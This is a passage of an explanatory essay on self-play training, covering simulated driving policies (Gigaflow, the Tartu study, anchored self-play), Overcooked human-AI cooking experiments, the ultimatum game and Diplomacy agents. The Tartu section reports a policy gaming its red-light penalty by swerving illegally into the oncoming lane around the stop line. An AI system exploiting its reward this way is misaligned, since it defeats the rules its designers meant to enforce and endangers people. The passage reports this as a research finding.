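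Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the policy on three benchmarks that other groups had designed. CARLA consists of longer drives with staged hazards, while nuPlan and Waymax use short scenes from recordings of real streets. The Gigaflow policy had not trained on any of the three, but on each it beat the previous best policy, which had been built or trained for that benchmark. On nuPlan it scored 93.8 out of 100, against 92.2 for the previous best. In Waymax it collided in 0.43 per cent of 44,097 scenes, against 4.59 per cent for a policy that imitated human drivers. The team judged that only five of its 187 collisions were both avoidable and the policy's fault. When it drove among copies of itself, all set to drive cautiously, it averaged 17.5 years and 3 million kilometres between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per crash reported to the police, but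 they share the road with other people.

The self-driving result is the best evidence for the optimistic view of simulated practice. OpenAI Five had shown that copies of an agent can stand in for people in zero-sum games. In traffic the copies had to get along, and a few thousand dollars of practice produced better results than years of specialist engineering and human recordings. The same run produced a policy that scored almost as human-like as models trained on human data. On a Waymo test that compares simulated traffic with recordings, it scored 0.62, compared with 0.66 for the best imitation model and 0.72 for the recordings themselves.

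### What Gigaflow's designers supplied

The policy learned from a detailed reward, without human examples. Agents earned a point for reaching a goal and lost points for colliding, leaving the road, accelerating harshly, driving against the direction of the lane, reversing, or crossing a stop line at a red light. At the start of each episode, every agent drew its own weights for most of these terms, with collisions weighted from 0 to 3 and red lights from 0 to 1. The network received the agent's own weights as an input, but not other agents' weights, so the same network could drive recklessly or carefully.

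The designers also added some bad drivers, which amounts to domain randomisation of driver behaviour. Up to 5 per cent of agents occasionally failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent sometimes braked sharply for no reason.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues kept every red light in training to ten seconds or less, so that agents with a substantial penalty for running one never had a reason to do so. The discount factor was 0.999 per step of 0.3 seconds, so a goal worth one point loses about 3 per cent of its value if the agent arrives ten seconds later, and about 18 per cent if it arrives a minute later. Leaving other rewards aside, an agent that loses 0.1 points for running a red light should wait ten seconds for it to change, but not a minute. The researchers report that the agents also waited at much longer lights in the benchmarks. This habit is useful, but it formed because the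 training removed the incentive to break the rule.

### How human the test traffic was

In nuPlan and Waymax, recordings of human drivers supply the streets and the starting positions. A program called the Intelligent Driver Model then controls the speed of the other cars, accelerating each one towards a preferred speed and slowing it to keep a gap from the vehicle ahead. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' description of their policy as driving "amidst recorded human drivers" is therefore only partly true. The benchmarks show that the policy can cope with real street layouts and with traffic unlike its training partners, but not whether people would find it predictable. The policy also hasn't driven a real car, and it received exact positions rather than camera images. Researchers may be able to add camera input separately, since *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) adapts a self-play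 policy to real camera images without using human trajectories.

The benchmarks are also easier than they look. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš et al., 2026) found that a simple program nearly solves the version of nuPlan on which Gigaflow had the top score. The program follows the lane, considers 15 possible speed plans and rejects any that would cause a collision. The paper also introduces a harder benchmark, with 1,000 crowded scenes and several kinds of traffic. The researchers' own self-play policy scored 59 out of 100 on it when the other cars ran the same kind of policy, 45 when they were rule-based and 37 when they replayed human recordings.

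Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that self-play policies overfit to their training partners. They are probably right, though the effect is smaller than the scores suggest. A rule-based planner, which had no training partners, also dropped from 29 in self-play traffic to 21 in replayed traffic, so the replayed traffic was harder. But a planner trained to imitate people rose from 34 to 38, which suggests that familiarity with the other drivers matters. The training partners may not have to be copies of the policy, since in *DriveZero* (2026) a policy trained among recorded and rule-based cars did about as well as self-play variants.

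### Anchoring self-play to human driving

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tried to replace most of the hand-designed reward with a small amount of human driving data. Their agents gained 1 point for reaching a destination and lost 1 for colliding or leaving the road. An agent with only that reward might arrive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road, so the team added a human anchor, a policy fitted to human behaviour that pulls the learner towards that behaviour during training. Researchers had already used such anchors in the board game Diplomacy.

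They first trained the anchor to predict what human drivers did in recordings from Waymo, the self-driving company. The recordings came from expert drivers operating Waymo's cars by hand, and the team used between ten minutes and 30 hours of them. They then froze the anchor and trained a new policy by self-play to minimise this loss:

L(θ) = L_PPO(θ) + λ · E[D_KL(h(·|o) ‖ π(·|o))]

θ (theta) stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy network. L_PPO is the loss of proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and reducing it makes actions that led to more reward than expected more likely. The second term is the pull towards human driving. For an observation o, h gives the anchor's probability for each action and π gives the policy's. E is an average over the situations that the policy gets into during training, which include many that no human driver recorded.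 λ (lambda) sets the strength of the pull, and Cornelisse and colleagues fixed it at 0.075.

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D_KL(h ‖ π) = Σ h(a|o) · ln[h(a|o) / π(a|o)]

The sum runs over all actions a. Suppose that at a junction the anchor gives way with probability 0.8 and goes with probability 0.2. If the policy gives way with probability 0.6, the divergence is about 0.09. It rises to 1.36 at probability 0.1 and to 3.19 at 0.01. The penalty is therefore mild for small differences and heavy for a policy that almost never does what people usually do.

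Because λ is small, the reward can still override the anchor where copying it would cause a crash. This is often necessary, because an anchor fitted to 30 minutes of driving completed only 37 per cent of test scenes without an incident when it drove by itself. The policy trained with that anchor completed 97 per cent.

Training ran for 20 billion steps, or about 63 years of simulated driving, and took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. Cornelisse and colleagues tested the policies in 10,000 new scenes in which the other road users replayed their recorded movements. They counted a collision as the policy's fault if the car it controlled drove into a vehicle in front. For comparison, they also tested SMART, a model trained to imitate recorded traffic.

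| Policy | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure self-play | None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| SMART (imitation) | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

Anchoring self-play to half an hour of human driving cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, to less than half the rate of a model given 52 days of human driving. The collisions were also milder: 2.0 per cent of them changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles an hour, compared with 23.3 per cent under pure self-play. In videos, the anchored policy kept longer gaps, cut in less and gave way at junctions. It took an average of 6.4 seconds to finish a scene, while pure self-play took 3.8 seconds. Pure self-play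 rushed because discounting makes later rewards worth less.

With a ten-minute anchor, total collisions rose from 2.7 to 3.9 per cent, even though fewer were the policy's fault. Other cars were evidently running into it more often, perhaps because it drove hesitantly and cars that follow a recording cannot brake. With a 30-minute anchor, the policy left the road more than twice as often as under pure self-play, and it completed 96.8 per cent of scenes without any incident, against 96.7 per cent. The anchor therefore made the driving gentler and changed the kinds of mistakes, but did not much reduce their total number.

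Replayed traffic may also favour an anchored policy. The people in a recording were reacting to the car that was there at the time, and in the replay they leave gaps for it whatever the policy does. A policy that drives at a human pace will tend to be where those gaps are. This advantage should be smaller with rule-based cars, which react to the car ahead. In 200 especially difficult scenes, the 30-minute anchor cut at-fault collisions from 4.9 to 2.6 per cent with replayed traffic, but only from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent with rule-based traffic. Among policies trained on 10,000 scenes instead of 50,000, the anchor did not reduce the rate with rule-based traffic. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from matching the recording. However, rule-based cars aren't people either, and nobody has yet tested the policy with human drivers.

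The policy also relied on human data beyond the half hour, since its training worlds took their streets, starting positions and destinations from up to 50,000 recorded scenes. When it practised in only ten scenes, it caused a collision in about 14 per cent of tests, even with the 30-minute anchor. The small sample of human conduct was so useful because the policy could apply it in many realistic situations.

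### The policy trained in Tartu

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) looked at traffic rules directly. The researchers, from the University of Tartu in Estonia, trained two policies on a detailed map of the city, where they hope to run one on a real car. The rewards were similar to Gigaflow's and included a penalty for crossing a stop line at a red light, but nothing for giving way at a junction or a pedestrian crossing. The team tested one policy, which had trained for 57 simulated years, in situations they constructed on the map.

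In 63 tests at junctions and roundabouts, a car on the main road met a car from a side road that was supposed to give way at a marked line. The cars would have collided if both had kept their speed. There were no collisions, but in 59 per cent of the tests the car on the main road gave way even though it had priority. Sisask and colleagues then repeated the tests with the lines hidden from the policy. The only change was that one car that had ignored its line now gave way. As far as these tests show, the lines had no useful influence on the policy.

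They also built 64 scenes with a pedestrian at a crossing. When the pedestrian was waiting at the kerb, the car stopped in 39 per cent of the scenes. When the pedestrian was already walking across, it stopped in 14 per cent, passed behind the pedestrian in 71 per cent and drove across in front of them in 15 per cent.

The red-light penalty failed in a different way. The stop lines in the training simulator covered only the lane entering the junction, so the policy learned to avoid the penalty by swerving illegally into the oncoming lane and driving around the line. The team inspected 110 red-light violations in CARLA and found that about 16 per cent were of this kind, even though the policy's red-light weight was set to its maximum. Most of the others arose because CARLA defines a violation differently.

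The agents did learn one traffic rule almost perfectly, which was to turn from the correct lane. In 128 tests where a car started in the wrong lane for its turn, it changed lanes in time in all but one. The rule was already implicit in the rewards, because the waypoints that earned reward lay along legal routes and the agents also gained by staying in lane.

### Avoiding harm and following a convention

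A simple game shows why the Tartu policy could avoid every collision and still ignore the rule about who gives way. Suppose that two cars meet at a junction, and that going first is worth 1 point, going second 0.9, a collision −1, and a standstill 0. The first number in each cell is this car's reward:

| | Other car goes | Other car waits |
|---|---|---|
| This car goes | −1, −1 | 1, 0.9 |
| This car waits | 0.9, 1 | 0, 0 |

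There are two good outcomes, and in each exactly one car waits. Neither driver could do better by changing their choice alone, and the total reward is 1.9 either way. Self-play strongly favours these outcomes over a collision, but the rewards don't favour one of them over the other. Any cue that both cars can observe, such as which is slightly closer or faster, will decide which one waits. The traffic code happens to use a painted line. Copies of the same network will tend to use the same cue, so they get through safely, but a human driver on the main road will expect the other car to stop at the line.

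Agents trained by self-play rarely collide when the reward includes a penalty for collisions. In an earlier paper, *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) rewarded agents only for arriving, staying on the road and not colliding. In 10,000 new scenes, 99.8 per cent of the agents reached their goals and 0.44 per cent collided. The penalty is essential, however. In the Tartu simulator, each agent had a collision-penalty weight drawn at random from between 0 and 1. By chance, about 19 per cent of pairs of drivers would include at least one with a weight below 0.1, but 49 per cent of the collisions involved such a driver.

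Conventions differ from other driving lessons because several would work equally well. Practice among copies may settle on one, as it did when Gigaflow's cars took turns to merge, but it will match the one people use only by luck or with extra information. Designers can supply that information through the reward or through human data. Safety also depends partly on conventions. Sisask and colleagues watched 117 cases in which their policy ran a stop sign in CARLA. Most did no harm, but in 14 per cent the car failed to stop for other traffic and created a dangerous situation.

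The waiting pedestrian is closer to a moral case than the junction is, because the two outcomes are not equally good. Stopping delays the driver by a few seconds and benefits someone else. Pedestrians in the Tartu simulator followed fixed paths and earned no reward, and the driver's reward did not depend on how long they waited. If anything, the policy stopped surprisingly often, and caution about a person who might step out explains that at least as well as consideration does.

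*SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that simulated traffic can be made more human-like without recordings of human behaviour. The researchers trained cars, cyclists and pedestrians together by self-play. On a later edition of the Waymo realism test, their policy scored 0.721, slightly above a self-play policy with a human anchor (0.717) but below an imitation model (0.752). However, they supplied some of what a human anchor would have provided through the rewards they wrote for each type of road user. Pedestrians had an incentive to use crossings and wait at the kerb, and a car's collision penalty doubled if it hit a pedestrian.

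Some conventions are harder to write down than others. Sisask and colleagues suggest a simple penalty for driving past a pedestrian who is waiting to cross, but they have not found a general rule for deciding whether a car has given way at a line, even though their simulator records the exact position of every car. For cases like that, they propose combining self-play with human data, as Cornelisse and colleagues did. But an anchor fitted to human data copies what drivers usually do, whether or not they should. The Waymo recordings show experts driving a test car, and a policy anchored to ordinary drivers in a hurry would learn their habits instead.

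### Would a larger model have learned the rules?

Another explanation, from Sisask and colleagues, is that their models were too small and trained too briefly. Each has about 600,000 adjustable numbers, a tenth as many as Gigaflow, and 57 years is less than 1 per cent of Gigaflow's experience. Gigaflow's results give this explanation some support. It mastered some manoeuvres only late in training, and it ran very few red lights even though, as far as Sisask and colleagues can tell, its penalty was much like theirs. More scale could well fix the Tartu policy's wrong turns and stop it getting stuck in tight bends.

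Limited scale is a less convincing explanation for the failure to give way. Sisask and colleagues tried larger models in preliminary experiments, and size made little difference. The anchored policy of Cornelisse and colleagues has about 650,000 parameters, nearly the same as the Tartu policy, yet it gives way more readily than its unanchored twin. So a network of that size can represent giving way if something in training favours it. Chang and colleagues, whose network is as large as Gigaflow's, still warn that right-of-way conventions and traffic rules may not emerge when the objectives leave them out. More practice at the junction game would make a policy better at reaching one of the two good outcomes, but both would still be worth the same. A more capable policy might also find the gap beside a stop line sooner. Training a Gigaflow-sized policy with no reward for giving way and testing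 it at the Tartu junctions would settle the matter, but nobody has reported doing that.

In *CounterPlay*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) started with a policy that had already trained for 100 billion steps and found that further self-play mostly repeated its remaining failures. Few were crashes. In most, the car ran out of time because it kept giving way or was stuck in a standoff. The researchers made progress by rewinding to before the failure and letting the car try again in a different style, often a bolder one, provided that no other vehicle did worse as a result. The careful drivers in these standoffs had learned to avoid harm but had no agreed way to decide who should go first.

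## Overcooked: cooperating with an unfamiliar human partner

Researchers tested the self-play drivers against recordings and simple programs, but they have paired self-play agents with real people in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a plate and serve. Each soup earns both cooks the same reward, so neither can do well at the other's expense.

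### The first experiment with people

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built this version and designed five kitchens for it. In Coordination Ring, the cooks walk around a central block and collide unless they go the same way round. In Forced Coordination, a counter separates them and neither can make soup alone. In Counter Circuit, passing onions across the middle counter is more efficient than carrying them round.

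Carroll and colleagues expected self-play to fail here, although it had worked in zero-sum games, where an opponent's mistakes only help the agent. When two players share a reward, a mistake by one hurts both, especially when the other was relying on perfect play. The team suspected that OpenAI Five had done well alongside human teammates because of its individual skill rather than coordination with them.

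To test this, they recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen. They used half the games to fit a network that predicts a person's next action, and the other half to fit a second network that stood in for people in tests. One agent then trained with the first network as its partner, whereas the human anchor in the driving work acted on the learner's own policy. This agent usually began training in self-play, because agents that started with a competent human model tended to leave all the cooking to it. The comparison agents trained by self-play or in a population of three agents that learned together.

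The rival agents scored very well when paired with agents like themselves. With the human stand-in, they struggled to match even an agent that only imitated people, and did much worse than the agent trained with a human model.

Sixty people then played all five kitchens, and each person was paired with one type of agent. The agent trained with a human model did best in three kitchens and roughly matched the better rival in the other two. Overall, its lead was statistically significant over both the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained agent (p < 0.01). But Carroll and colleagues had discarded 41 games, many of them with people who mostly watched the agent or got in its way, apparently to see what it would do. With those games included, the lead over self-play just missed significance (p = 0.06). The discarded games matter because an agent that works with the public will meet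 many people who test its limits.

The gap was also smaller with people than with the stand-in, probably because people adapt. In one kitchen, the self-play cook kept trying to carry soup through one corner even when someone was standing there, and people learned to keep out of it. Some of the cooperation in the self-play scores therefore came from the humans adjusting to the cook.

### Two equally good conventions

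In Coordination Ring, the self-play agents usually expected everyone to walk clockwise, or everyone to walk anticlockwise, for a given part of the job. People had no fixed preference, so the agents kept colliding with them until the person gave way. The self-play drivers had the same difficulty at the junction, and a simpler game makes it easy to measure. Two cooks meet in a corridor, and each must keep to its own left or its own right. The table gives the reward that both receive:

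| | Second cook keeps left | Second cook keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| First cook keeps left | 1 | 0 |
| First cook keeps right | 0 | 1 |

Self-play soon settles on one of the two conventions and scores 1 every time. A second training run that starts from different random numbers may settle on the other convention and also score 1. If it does, an agent from the first run paired with an agent from the second will score 0.

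Cross-play is the test that exposes this. Researchers train several agents separately, usually with the same method and different random starts, and pair agents from different runs. If a fraction p of the runs settles on the left, the average score for randomly matched runs is

p² + (1 − p)²

The cross-play score is 0.5 when the runs split evenly between left and right. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes this case with robots that swerve left or right and crash half the time. The score rises to 0.82 when nine runs in ten choose left, and to 1 when they all do. A perfect score can therefore be misleading, because agents that all keep left will still walk into a person who keeps right.

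Sometimes an agent can avoid the problem by choosing an option that stands out. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers and get a reward only if they pull the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the nine, so two separately trained agents that choose among them at random will match one time in nine and average about 0.11. If both reason that the nine are impossible to tell apart, they will pull the tenth and get 0.9 every time. Few kitchens have an option that stands out this way, but a cook, unlike a lever-puller, can watch what its partner does and change sides.

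Gessler, Dizdarevic and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, traced much of the cross-play failure in the original kitchens to unfamiliar situations rather than to conventions. A partner with slightly different timing can put an agent in a situation it never met in training, and the agent may then stop functioning altogether. Broader practice can fix this even if it teaches nothing about conventions. They conclude that the original game is a poor test of coordination with strangers, so good scores in it deserve some caution.

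### Practice with varied partners

Fictitious Co-Play addresses both problems by training an agent with varied partners. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, first trained 32 agents separately by self-play, so that they would settle on different conventions. They kept three versions, or checkpoints, of each: one from before training, one from when the agent earned about half its final reward, and the finished one. A new agent then practised with all 96 versions, which no longer learned, so it had to adapt to them.

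The new agent did much worse without the weaker checkpoints. With a model of a human player as partner, its team delivered an average of 10.6 soups a game, but only 4.7 when Strouse and colleagues left those checkpoints out. With a partner that acted at random, deliveries fell from 8.6 to 1.0. One likely reason is that people in these games stood still most of the time, which a finished self-play partner rarely does. Deliveries rose from 8.4 with 4 training partners to 10.6 with 32, but only to 10.8 with 128.

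In a study with 114 people, those paired with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than those paired with any other agent, including one trained with a human model. People also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent, though only narrowly over the human-model agent (p = 0.047). One participant said that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me", while others got stuck until the person moved.

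A population still contains only the styles that its members happened to learn. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, replaced it with a generative partner model, which works as follows:

1. An encoder network reads a recorded game and compresses the player's style into a short list of numbers.
2. A decoder network takes such a list, along with the game so far, and predicts what a player of that style would do next.
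3. For each training game, the system draws a new list at random, and the decoder plays the partner that the list describes. Many of these partners fall between the recorded styles.
4. If some human games are available, the designers can adjust the networks to them and draw lists close to the average human one.

Eighty people played with nine types of agent in the two hardest kitchens. One was Counter Circuit. The other was a variant that allows tomato soup as well as onion soup, where a wrong ingredient can spoil the dish. These are the average scores for seven of the nine:

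| Partners used in training | Counter Circuit | Two-soup kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play population | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| Generative model of that population | 57.9 | 65.4 |
| Population rewarded for variety | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| Generative model of that population | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Model that imitates human games | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| Generative model of human games | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| Generative model of the varied population, adjusted to human games | 91.1 | 93.1 |

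The best agent used both simulated variety and human data. It scored ten points higher in Counter Circuit than the agent that used the same varied population without human data, a gain of nearly three standard errors. In the two-soup kitchen it scored five points higher, little more than one standard error. How the designers made the simulated partners mattered more. In Counter Circuit, replacing the Fictitious Co-Play population with one rewarded for variety added 50 points.

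The human-model agent easily beat Fictitious Co-Play in these results, the reverse of what Strouse and colleagues found. Liang and colleagues used a population of 8 agents, with three checkpoints each, while Strouse and colleagues used 32. The smaller population alone is unlikely to explain the reversal, because a population of 8 still managed 9.1 deliveries in the earlier tests. Liang and colleagues also had two and a half to three times as much human play for each kitchen, and tested only difficult kitchens. How simulated partners rank against human data therefore depends a good deal on how well the researchers carried out each method.

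Generative models also reproduce the gaps in their data. One population in the study never learned to use tomatoes in the two-soup kitchen. The generative model fitted to it never used them either, and the agent that trained with this model scored only 34.7 with people. As with the robotic hand, varying known behaviour does not add behaviour that is missing altogether.

In *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025) searched such a model for the partners that the learner handled worst. Searching only for low scores produced partners that stood in a corner and did nothing, so they looked for the largest regret, which is the partner's score with a copy of itself minus its score with the learner. A partner that scores 100 with its copy and 40 with the learner has a regret of 60. A partner that does nothing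 scores 0 with both, so its regret is 0. In tests with 40 people, the method raised scores by 38 per cent over the previous best method in the two-soup kitchen, but made no significant difference in Counter Circuit.

### Practice in varied kitchens

Carroll and colleagues suggested in 2019 that self-play might do better if one agent had to cope with arbitrary kitchens. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues tested this in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025). Their program can generate about 10¹⁷ solvable kitchens, and a single policy played both cooks in a stream of them for 3 billion steps. The human games in Strouse and colleagues' study ran at five steps a second, and at that pace 3 billion steps would take about 19 years. At the program's top speed, they take five hours on one graphics card.

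An agent that always works in one kitchen can learn a fixed route, such as going to the third square from the left. That route is useless when the pots move, so an agent that practises in many kitchens has to learn something more general. Jha and colleagues found that agents trained in one kitchen, including those trained with varied partners, scored zero in all 100 new kitchens.

More surprisingly, training in varied kitchens also helped with unfamiliar partners. In a study with 80 people, the new agent beat Fictitious Co-Play in two kitchens, even though Fictitious Co-Play had trained in them and the new agent had never seen them. It scored below E3T, a self-play method that adds random actions to the partner's play and trains the agent to predict them. Despite its lower score, people rated the new agent more highly than E3T, and it collided with them least. Jha and colleagues suggest that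 it lost points by going along with people's poor plans.

Training in varied kitchens does not remove arbitrary conventions, however. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained several agents in this way and compared them in Coordination Ring. When holding an onion in the bottom left corner, some went clockwise and others anticlockwise. In a separate game, where two players must meet at the same goal, agents trained this way scored only about half as much with new partners in new layouts as agents that had also practised with varied partners.

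That combination is the newest remedy. Zhang and colleagues trained six agents across many kitchens and kept early, middle and late checkpoints of each. They then trained another agent with all of these as partners, again across many kitchens. This last agent also had to predict the next state of the game, which requires some expectation of what the partner will do. When 73 people played with six types of agent, it scored highest and people rated it the most adaptable, although it had never trained in either of the test kitchens and four of the others had.

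The agent gathered information about its partner during play, much as the robotic hand worked out a block's size by handling it. Zhang and colleagues could estimate a simulated partner's skill from the agent's memory, and their estimates for human partners loosely matched the experience those people reported. The agent was more likely to finish filling one pot itself when its partner was weak, but with a strong partner it put its onion in the nearer pot and left the rest to the partner.

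### How large the gap is in 2026

Simulation can now produce better partners than the stubborn self-play cook of 2019, but people and agents still do not work together as smoothly as agents do with each other. In tests with 40 people, *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) found that mixed teams generally scored lower than pairs of agents, and attributed this to differences in the people's experience with the game. A lower score in this comparison could reflect either the agent's failure to cooperate or the person's slow play, so pairs of people are a better baseline. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) reports that human pairs improved from game to game as they worked out a shared strategy, while human–AI teams did not improve. People in the mixed teams took on more of the deliveries, but this did not affect the score. A policy that no longer learns can adjust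 to a partner within a game, but it cannot build on that adjustment in later games unless its memory carries over.

Language models, by contrast, have read a great deal about how people share work, but there is less evidence on how well they cook with strangers. *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (2025) combines a language model with a fast rule-based controller so the agent can act in real time beside a person. *DuoCook* (2026) has one model control both cooks, which tests planning but not cooperation with a stranger. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which language-model agents met unfamiliar simulated partners in written scenarios such as haggling. The agents managed some of the negotiations but did badly when they had to persuade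 others or enforce a norm. The contest took place in 2024, so its results are weak evidence about current models.

### Partners, kitchens or human data

In a familiar kitchen, varied training partners seem to improve cooperation with a stranger the most. Removing the weaker partners cut Fictitious Co-Play's deliveries by more than half, and better simulated partners raised scores with real people by more than the human games did. An agent working in a new kitchen also needs to train in varied kitchens, and the other methods scored nothing without that variety. Human data is the most efficient supplement, since a few dozen games can direct simulated practice towards the way people actually play. This ranking is provisional because Zhang and colleagues combined varied partners with varied kitchens but did not compare the result with any agent trained on human data. The obvious next experiment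 is to add human games to their method.

The result may also depend on how simple the kitchens are, since a few dozen partners can cover most of the ways to make onion soup. Strouse and colleagues warn that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large population, and ordinary social life is far more complex than any such game. Human data would probably matter more there, because designers could not expect to produce the relevant habits by training partners from different random starts.

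These results all concern social competence. Like OpenAI Five's heroes at full team spirit, the two cooks share every point, so the game doesn't test whether an agent would help another when doing so lowered its own score. People liked the agent that kept out of their way, but it had learned to do so in kitchens where collisions meant less soup. The same skill could be used for other purposes, and Jha and colleagues note that nobody knows whether similar training could produce a machine able to harm strangers across a wide range of situations.

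## Diplomacy and the ultimatum game: bargaining with people

The two cooks in Overcooked shared every point, but people who bargain want different terms even though both want a deal. The ultimatum game reduces bargaining to one offer and one reply. A proposer suggests how to split 100 units with a responder. If the responder accepts, each gets the proposed share, and if not, both get nothing.

### Why self-play ends at an offer of 1

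Suppose two agents learn this game by playing each other, and each earns only its own units as reward. If the responder accepts an offer of x with probability q(x), its expected reward is x × q(x), which rises with q for any offer above zero. Training therefore makes the responder more willing to accept every positive offer. The proposer, meanwhile, gains by cutting its offer from x to x − 1 whenever

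q(x − 1) / q(x) > (100 − x) / (101 − x)

At an offer of 40, the right-hand side is 60/61, so cutting the offer by one unit raises the proposer's expected payoff unless it reduces the chance of acceptance by more than about 1.6 per cent. Once the responder accepts nearly every offer, every cut raises that payoff, and the offer falls to about 1. The responder loses very little by refusing a single unit, so it learns slowly to accept tiny offers. A short training run may therefore stop at a more generous split, and more self-play brings the offer closer to 1.

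People do not play this way. Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen (2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40 per cent on average and that responders refused 16 per cent of offers. Treating 84 per cent as the acceptance rate for a typical offer gives these rough expected gains for the proposer:

Offer of 40: 60 × 0.84 ≈ 50

Offer of 50: 50 × 1 = 50, if everyone accepts

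Offer of 1: 99 × q(1)

An offer of 1 does as well as the other two only if more than half of people accept it. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that people refuse small shares more often than large ones. If one person in five accepted, the proposer would average about 20 units, rather than the 99 it learned to expect in self-play.

Practice also moves people in the opposite direction. Cooper and Dutcher (2011, republished online in 2025), in *The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games*, pooled seven studies in which people played repeatedly with strangers. With experience, responders became more likely to refuse low offers and to accept high ones. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that people refused somewhat less often when there was more to divide. They also found that proposers offered a smaller share of a larger sum, but *Stake size effects in ultimatum game and dictator game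 offers* (2019) found almost no effect of the sum on offers.

The self-play result is an equilibrium, which means that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, but the game has other equilibria. In one, the responder refuses anything below 40 and the proposer offers 40. Which offer is wise depends on what the responder will refuse, which the rules of the game don't determine and which varies from place to place. *Social preferences across different populations* describes an experiment in Israel, Japan, the United States and Yugoslavia in which bargaining differed from the selfish prediction in every country, but offers were highest in the United States and Yugoslavia and lowest in Israel.

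### How Diplomacy works

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players, each controlling a European power before the First World War, compete for 34 supply centres on a map of 75 regions. A player who holds 18 centres wins outright. The players negotiate privately in pairs before each move, and their agreements are not binding. They then reveal their orders simultaneously. All units have equal strength, so an attack on a defended region normally fails without support from another unit, which can belong to another player. As *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) explains, the game's design means nobody can win without help.

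Most games end without an outright winner. When that happened in these experiments, each player's share of the score was proportional to the square of its number of centres. Seven equally good players would average 14.3 per cent each.

The shares always add up to 100 per cent, so the game is zero-sum among all seven players. But any two players can gain together at the expense of the other five, so Diplomacy lacks the guarantee, which helped OpenAI Five, that a strategy no opponent can beat is safe against anyone. Allies also need conventions, as drivers at a junction do, because one army has to attack while the other supports it. For larger choices, too, players have to predict how others will respond, such as whether a neighbour will take an unguarded border as a sign of trust or as an opportunity.

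### Self-play without human data

Researchers at Meta, then called Facebook, began with "no-press" Diplomacy, a version in which players can communicate only through their moves. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021), Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. A player often has more than 10²⁰ legal combinations of orders, so one network produced a short list for each player and another estimated how good the resulting positions were. The program then computed an approximate equilibrium among the listed orders, tried small variations on them, and trained both networks on the result.

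In a two-player version, France against Austria, DORA played 26 games against top human players, who could practise against it beforehand as much as they liked. It averaged 78 per cent after a correction for luck. The researchers then trained DORA for the full game and played it against six copies of another agent. One such opponent, SearchBot, combined a model of human play with a short search for better moves.

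| Single agent | Six opponents | Score of the single agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA, first run | DORA, second run | 7.5% |
| DORA, second run | DORA, first run | 3.2% |
| Agent started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA easily beat outsiders when its copies held the other seats, but it scored below an equal share among human-like players. Agents from two separate runs of the same method also could not play well with each other, like the Overcooked agents that had settled on different directions. The agent that started from human games used the same kind of self-play and did more than three times as well as DORA among the SearchBots. It did best when the researchers kept its original, human-trained list of suggested moves throughout and stopped training early.

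An earlier agent had shown the same effect. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent trained on more than 150,000 human games and then trained further by self-play. A later Meta paper, *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022), reports that the self-play made the agent stronger among other self-play agents but weaker among agents that imitated people. So the ultimatum game's lesson about extra practice also holds in a much larger game.

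### A tournament with 62 people

The 2022 paper introduced Diplodocus, which learned by self-play with a human anchor, a pull towards human behaviour like the one Cornelisse and colleagues later used for driving. During planning, Diplodocus treated the other players as a mixture of types, some closely tied to human habits and others freer to maximise their score. Diplodocus itself played near the freer end of that range.

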